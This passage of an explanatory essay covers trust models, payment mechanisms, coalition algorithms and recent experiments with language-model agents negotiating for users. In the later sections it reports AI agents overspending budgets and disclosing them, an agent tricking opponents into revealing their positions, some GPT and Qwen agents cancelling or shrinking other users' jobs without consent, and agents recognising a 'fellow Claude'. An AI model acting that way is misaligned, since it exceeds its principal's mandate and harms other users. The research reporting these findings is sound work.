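The model also assumes that an agent's behaviour does not change. A contractor that has kept 98 promises and broken none scores 0.99, and still scores 0.90 if it then breaks ten in a row. A self-interested contractor could build up a good record on small jobs and cheat on a large one. The model also gives witnesses no reason to tell the truth and only limits the damage when they don't.

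### Paying for results

Dash, Ramchurn and Jennings proposed combining trust with mechanism design in 2004, so that a buyer could choose contractors by reliability as well as cost. The obvious method is to ask contractors how reliable they are and then run a Vickrey auction on the expected gain. Suppose a task is worth 100 to the buyer if it succeeds and nothing if it fails:

| | Cost | Chance of success | Expected gain |
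|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 40 | 50% | 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 |
| Contractor 2 | 50 | 90% | 0.9 × 100 − 50 = 40 |

Contractor 2 should get the job. But if contractor 1 claims to be 95% reliable, its expected gain appears to be 55 and it wins. The auction pays it 55, which is the expected value it promised (95) minus the 40 available from contractor 2. It receives this payment whether or not it succeeds, and makes a profit of 15 from the lie.

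Ramchurn and colleagues start from a remedy by Porter and others that sets the payment after the work is done. The winner receives the value it delivered minus the gain that was available without it. If contractor 2 wins honestly, it receives 100 − 10 = 90 for a success and pays 10 for a failure. On average it receives 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 10 = 80, leaving a profit of 30 after costs. If contractor 1 wins by lying, it receives 100 − 40 = 60 for a success and pays 40 for a failure. It receives 10 on average, for an expected loss of 30 after costs. Under this rule, a winner's expected profit is its true gain minus the best gain available from anyone else, so winning is profitable only for the contractor that is the best choice.

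This works if contractors know their own reliability, but they may misjudge it. In the paper's running example, a company called PoorRender thinks its film images are good enough, but its client does not. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore let every agent report on every other and combine the reports into a single measure of trust, for instance by averaging them.

Agents can then gain by understating their rivals' chances of success. In one example, two agents with no costs compete for a task worth 1, and their chances of success, averaged across reports, are 0.7 and 0.8. Under a simple extension of Porter's rule, the weaker agent can report that its rival has no chance, win the task and expect a profit of 0.1, whereas it would earn nothing by telling the truth.

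The 2009 paper solves this by paying the losers as well. Each agent receives a reward based on whether the task succeeds, whoever performs it, minus an amount that the agent's own reports cannot change. In a variant of the example, each agent receives 0.4 if the task succeeds and pays 0.6 if it fails. An agent with a 0.7 chance of success therefore expects 0.1 if it does the task itself and 0.2 if a rival with a 0.8 chance does it, so it now does better by telling the truth and letting the rival win.

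Honesty is a dominant strategy here only if each agent assumes the others' reports are true. Otherwise, it is the best reply only to agents that are honest. A more basic flaw in the 2004 version was that payments did not depend on success, so agents could still profit from false reports. Ramchurn and colleagues said that their mechanism worked however the reports were combined. But in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015) found that a mechanism of this kind is truthful if and only if the combined trust is linear in each report when the others stay fixed. A weighted average meets this condition.

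Someone must also observe whether the task succeeded and report it honestly. In the example with two contractors, a client that falsely reports a failure collects 10 from contractor 2 instead of paying it 90. Ramchurn and colleagues reply that the client would not want to bankrupt a contractor it will need again, but this does little to protect one it will never rehire.

The contractors also have to accept possible losses. Contractor 2 makes 40 when it succeeds but loses 60 when it fails, because it bears its costs of 50 and makes the payment of 10. A small firm might refuse those terms even though it expects to gain on average. Paying the losers can also leave the buyer with a loss. If the agents in the last example might be only 30% reliable, the buyer has to lower the penalty for failure to 0.3 and raise the reward for success to 0.7 so that they are all willing to take part. If two agents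 then turn out to be 80% reliable, the buyer expects to pay them 1 in total for a task with an expected value of 0.8. Ramchurn and colleagues reduce such payments by making the deduction depend on the other agents' reports, but payments in and out still need not balance.

Collusion also undermines the rule. If contractor 1 agrees to stay out of the auction, the gain available without contractor 2 falls from 10 to zero. Contractor 2 then receives 10 more, which the two can share. Repeated auctions allow other forms of manipulation, such as accepting early losses to spread damaging reports about a competitor.

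The last obstacle is computation time. With several clients and tasks, the value of each task depends on who performs it, so the number of possible allocations grows very fast. With 20 clients and 15 contractors, the worst cases took 34 seconds for five tasks, 40 minutes for eight and three days for ten.

### Forming coalitions

Some jobs are too large for one agent, and others are cheaper when agents share them. Delivery companies can combine their routes, for example, and buyers can order in bulk. Once someone has estimated what each possible coalition would earn, the next problem is to divide the agents into coalitions that earn the most in total. The number of possible divisions grows very quickly, from 15 for four agents to more than 51 trillion for 20.

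Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2009), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*, made the search manageable by sorting the groupings according to the sizes of their coalitions. The 15 groupings of four agents fall into five size patterns. Suppose that agent A earns 10 alone, B 12, C 8 and D 10. In pairs, AB earns 30, AC 22, AD 24, BC 26, BD 20 and CD 28. In threes, ABC earns 36, ABD 34, ACD 30 and BCD 40. All four together earn 46.

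| Group sizes | Groupings | Average total | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 46 | 46 |
| 3 + 1 | 4 | 45 | 40 + 12 = 52 |
| 2 + 2 | 3 | 50 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| 2 + 1 + 1 | 6 | 45 | 30 + 12 + 12 = 54 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 | 40 | 4 × 12 = 48 |

The upper bound adds the best value for each group size, even if that puts the same agent in two groups. The algorithm also calculates the average from the list of coalition values, without examining any groupings. Since the best grouping in a pattern is at least as good as the average, some division into two pairs must earn at least 50. This rules out both keeping all four agents together and leaving them all separate. The algorithm then searches the three ways of forming two pairs and finds that AB and CD earn 58. No other pattern can reach that, so the search ends after three groupings. In larger problems, the algorithm also abandons a partly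 built grouping as soon as it can no longer beat the best one found.

With 27 agents, the algorithm found the best grouping in 0.175% of the time that the fastest previous method needed. Rahwan and colleagues measured this on their own test data, which they designed after proving that the usual test data were biased. The older method, dynamic programming, has a firmer guarantee on its running time, but it gives no answer until it finishes.

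The new algorithm is "anytime", meaning that it can stop early and still return a usable answer, with a guaranteed limit on how far that answer is from the best. Its first answer was usually guaranteed to be worth at least 40% of the best possible total, whereas earlier anytime methods could guarantee only 8% with 25 agents. On the hardest test data with 25 agents, it reached 90% of the best total in about a tenth of its full running time.

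The algorithm still needs a value for every possible coalition, and 27 agents can form more than 134 million. It also assumes that a coalition earns the same no matter how the other agents group themselves, which would be wrong for two groups of delivery companies competing for the same customers.

After the best grouping is found, its members must still divide what they earn, and some may leave if their share is too small. If A and B earn 30 together and A takes 18, B gets 12. If C and D earn 28 together and D takes 16, C also gets 12. B and C then have 24 between them, but they could earn 26 by leaving to form their own pair. That would leave A and D with a pair that earns 24, and the total for all four would fall from 58 to 50. Equal shares within each pair would have kept both pairs together.

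In other cases, no division of the gains is stable. Suppose any two of three agents can earn 12 together, all three together also earn 12, and an agent alone earns nothing. If two share the 12 equally, the third can offer one of them 7 to switch, and the agent left out can then make a better offer. Rahwan and colleagues treat the sharing of gains as a separate problem. They say that when agents are self-interested, the designer must also find a way to make the best grouping worth joining.

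## What the research implies for AI agents with different principals

The methods described so far assume that someone has already given the agent numbers, such as a limit, a deadline or a set of weights. At the end of their 2001 paper, Jennings and colleagues noted that there was "virtually no work" on how a user could instruct an agent to negotiate. The user would have to tell the agent what attitude to take, how much it may decide alone and which terms it may vary. They also wanted agents to behave predictably, so that people could be sure their agent would stay within its mandate. And they wanted a shared catalogue of which technique suits which problem, because developers tended to use whatever they knew best.

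Once the user had supplied its numbers, an agent of the 1998 kind was easy to keep within a budget, because its formula could not produce an offer above the buyer's limit. The hard part was getting the right limit from the user. Most of today's AI agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text. Users can instruct these agents in ordinary sentences, but keeping them to those instructions is harder because no formula rules out offers that violate them.

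### Jennings's argument in 2026

On receiving the IJCAI award, Jennings argued in *The Age of AI Societies* (2026) that the technology of agentic AI is new but the science behind it is decades old. He thinks much of the current debate wrongly treats everything beyond building capable individual systems as an engineering problem. He writes that the next breakthrough "will not come from smarter agents" but from understanding societies of them. For example, a company's purchasing agent must deal with suppliers and banks that have their own information and aims and make their own decisions, so no central system can solve the whole problem.

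Jennings also makes this claim in milder forms. In the same essay, he concedes that building capable individual agents is "far from solved" and calls the organisation of their interactions "equally important". In the abstract of his award lecture, in IJCAI's *Invited Talks* (2026), he says that the next frontier lies "not simply" in more capable agents. His main historical analogy is that civilisation arose from cooperation and institutions, not from one exceptional mind. This fits the milder forms better, because the people who cooperated were already intelligent.

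In *The next frontier is not artificial intelligence, it's artificial societies*, from September, Jennings imagined a person's agent negotiating a mortgage with a bank's agent. He also described a supply chain in which every agent does exactly what its designer intended, and asked whether the chain as a whole would behave sensibly. Jennings bases these arguments on the history of his field. The links below between the older results and experiments with language models are inferences from the work.

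### Better models and overspent budgets

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees for a week in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. The agents then negotiated with no fixed protocol and no further human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

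Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Some of this gap may reflect Opus's skill at finding good opportunities, since the estimates cover only completed deals. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

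The participants did not notice the difference. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

The price gap supports the claim in the 2001 paper that the better decision model wins when the rules leave room for strategy. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found the same in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. Nine models played both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. In 39 cases where every pairing reached a deal, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, did when it played both sides, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less.

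Skill at bargaining did not guarantee that a model would stay within its budget. The share of cases in which a buyer overspent ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, and was 2.73% for OpenAI's o3, the best negotiator overall. This is the 2001 problem of keeping an agent within its mandate, and a designer can partly solve it with a check outside the model. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a tournament between language models and other kinds of negotiator, uses such a check. It gives the language models their exact limits in writing, but also subjects them to the same enforced rules on legal offers and concessions as the other negotiators.

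Such a check works only if the limit is set correctly. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some buyer models with budgets above the retail price paid more than retail, often after telling the seller their budget. Buyers with more to spend also pushed less hard for a discount. The average discount varied by almost nine percentage points across budgets.

These buyers treated what the user could afford as what the purchase was worth. A similar error can occur with the 1998 formula if the user bases the upper limit on what they can afford. Halfway to its deadline, a linear buyer with a range of 10 to 20 offers 15. If the user raises the upper limit to 30 because they have more money in the bank, the same buyer offers 20.

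An agent's mandate also covers more than price. One Project Deal agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had evidently learned his taste from the interview, but not that he didn't need another snowboard.

### Does it matter how people instruct their agents?

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) studied agents' instructions while holding the model constant. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations, and in the final round they negotiated the price of a chair, a lease and a job offer. The researchers used another model to score how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance.

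Agents with warm instructions reached more deals but got less from each, while dominant agents got more from the deals they made. Boulware agents faced a similar trade-off in the 1998 tournament. But the participants chose their own styles, so the warmer instructions may also have been better in other ways.

The instructions with the best combined results had the agent prepare before it spoke by ranking its goals, valuing each item, setting a price at which it would walk away and considering what the other side wanted. In effect, it worked out for itself much of what a designer had to supply to a 1998 agent. The newer agent reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for the joint value it created and the 93rd for the value it claimed.

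The agent that claimed the most value instead tricked its opponents into revealing their bargaining positions. The 1998 model assumes that limits stay private, which was safe for a program that could send only offers but isn't for an agent that holds its limits in text and answers questions. Opponents of the agent that used this trick also rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

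In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. The two results are compatible because Vaccaro and colleagues had far more negotiations in which to detect an effect. Their participants also spent days refining instructions, whereas Anthropic inferred aggressiveness from short interviews.

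### The advantage of answering first

Agents also have to choose whom to deal with. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market where customers' agents looked for a restaurant or contractor, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. A customer benefited only if the order met every requirement, and more so if the price was low.

When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. The agents did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves, and worse still with more options. In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

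All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. This doesn't harm the customer if the proposals are equally good, but the customer gets a worse deal if a better one is about to arrive. It also rewards businesses for answering quickly instead of improving their offers.

The 1998 acceptance rule offers some protection because the agent compares each offer with its own planned counter-offer. A sealed-bid auction goes further by removing the advantage of speed. A marketplace could do the same by holding all proposals until a closing time and then showing them together. Nobody has tested this in Magentic Marketplace. However, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference there for businesses listed first in the search results, so they might also compare simultaneous proposals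 fairly.

### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on Jennings's warning about whole systems. The study compared teams in which each user had an agent with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios and up to five models. In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while an Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Teams also generally did worse than a coordinator when users shared a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar or a group booking, though some of the gaps were small.

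This resembles Jennings's supply chain, in which capable agents combine into a poor system, except that many of these agents were not doing their jobs. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it committed.

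Better procedures helped. When the researchers reran failed bookings, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1% of them if payment was blocked until the agent had read its messages, and in 45.5% without that block. In the clinic, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when agents were instructed to book urgent patients instead of offering alternatives, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The coordinator, which did not have these instructions, had a success rate of 84.3%.

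Another problem was that the agents sharing the computing budget could stop each other's jobs. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Two of the properties on the 2001 list conflict here, because the group's total rises but a user whose job gets cancelled has little reason to take part. In ADEPT, agents had to negotiate for each other's resources.

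A coordinator works well for users who are willing to share one. BT's departments might have accepted that, but its competing vetting firms would hardly have let one agent set all their prices. A coordinator also relies on what users tell it. The scripted users in these scenarios described their priorities accurately, but real users competing for a budget might exaggerate. The payment rules of mechanism design address this incentive to exaggerate.

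### When agents share an owner

Rules can also fail when agents are less independent than the designer assumed. Jennings and his Southampton colleagues demonstrated this in 2004 with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual scores, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had run famous tournaments for programs playing this game, and those tournaments later inspired the design of Vaccaro and colleagues' competition.

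A Southampton team led by Jennings entered 60 programs in a 2004 rerun of the iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament. Each program opened with a prearranged sequence of moves so that teammates could recognise each other. When two teammates met, one then sacrificed its own score by cooperating for the rest of the match while the other defected. In a 100-round match with a ten-round signal, the defector would earn 450 points in the remaining 90 rounds, while two ordinary cooperators would earn 300 each over the whole match. The sacrificed programs defected against other teams' programs to hold down their scores. Southampton took the top three places, and many of its other programs finished near the bottom.

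The tournament also included a noisy version, in which random errors changed some moves, so teammates could fail to recognise each other. In a 2007 paper, Alex Rogers, Jennings and three colleagues treated this as a problem of sending a message over an unreliable channel, and used error-correcting codes to solve it.

The team's method reduced its total score, because a favoured program and a sacrificed one together earn 5 points per round, while two cooperators earn 6. The method still worked because the organisers ranked individual programs, which is a sensible way to choose a winner only if every program is designed to maximise its own score.

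The same weakness affects auctions. Contractors can collude by having one stay out so that another is paid more, and those with the same owner don't need to agree on how to share the gain. A company can now run many copies of one AI agent, so the operator of a marketplace that relies on competition between agents needs to know who owns them.

Agents with different owners may also recognise each other if they run on the same model. In Project Deal, one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they would go to "a fellow Claude". This is an anecdote, and Anthropic does not report that the recognition affected the price.

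### How much of the older theory carries over?

Theories that assume an agent with fixed preferences fit language models poorly. Bansal and colleagues told their agents what to maximise, and the agents still accepted the first proposal. This weakens any prediction that agents will find the best strategy under a given set of rules, but it does less damage to the rules themselves. In a Vickrey auction, an agent that knows what an item is worth to its principal only has to bid that amount, so a weaker model should lose less than it does in open bargaining. A designer could also let a language model discuss the terms of a deal while a formula sets the price.

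A more serious objection is that good rules between agents do not ensure that an agent does what its principal wants. An agent that misunderstands its principal's wishes will bid the wrong amount even in a perfectly designed auction. Bansal and colleagues attribute their customers' losses to agents' mistakes rather than to a conflict of interest between agent and customer, and suggest keeping people involved in high-stakes transactions. Jennings also wants people involved and says his most successful systems combined human judgement with the speed of agents.

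The trust measures from the previous section would not reveal this kind of failure, because they count broken promises and an agent doesn't break a promise by accepting a poor price. The Project Deal participants with the weaker model could not tell what a stronger model would have got them.

Individual models are improving rapidly, which is a reason not to read Jennings's forecast as saying that only societies matter. In the shared computing budget, a team of Opus 5 agents did almost as well as a Sonnet 5 coordinator, at 30% against 32%. The stronger model therefore made up for nearly all of the loss from dividing the work among separate agents. But better models don't solve every problem between principals. When two agents bargain over price alone, whatever one gains the other loses, so if both sides upgrade, their advantages may cancel out.

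Paliskara and colleagues note that a large number of agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. This supports Jennings's emphasis on organisation, but those agents shared a goal and did not need to bargain over whose interests came first. On this evidence, the version of his argument in the lecture abstract is more convincing than the claim that the next breakthrough will not come from smarter agents.

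Others in the field share his view that the older science still matters. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (2025), Emanuele La Malfa, Michael Wooldridge and colleagues argue that many developers have borrowed the vocabulary of multi-agent systems without its principles, and risk spending time on problems the field has already addressed. Some newer work does build on the older research. *TradeWar* (2026), which tests how well language models negotiate trades, cites both the 1998 and 2001 papers. David Parkes, a Harvard computer scientist who works on mechanism design, wrote in the abstract for his award lecture at the 2026 conference, published by IJCAI, that collective intelligence depends on "mechanisms, incentives, and institutions" as well as capable agents.

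These views come from people who built the field, including Wooldridge, who co-wrote the 2001 paper. The experiments offer more independent support, since a rule as simple as reading messages before paying made a large difference. But the researchers had to find the right rule for each setting. Appointing a team lead improved results with the shared computing budget, while letting only a lead place the order had almost no effect on group bookings. The catalogue that Jennings and his co-authors asked for in 2001 would have to record which rules work in which settings.
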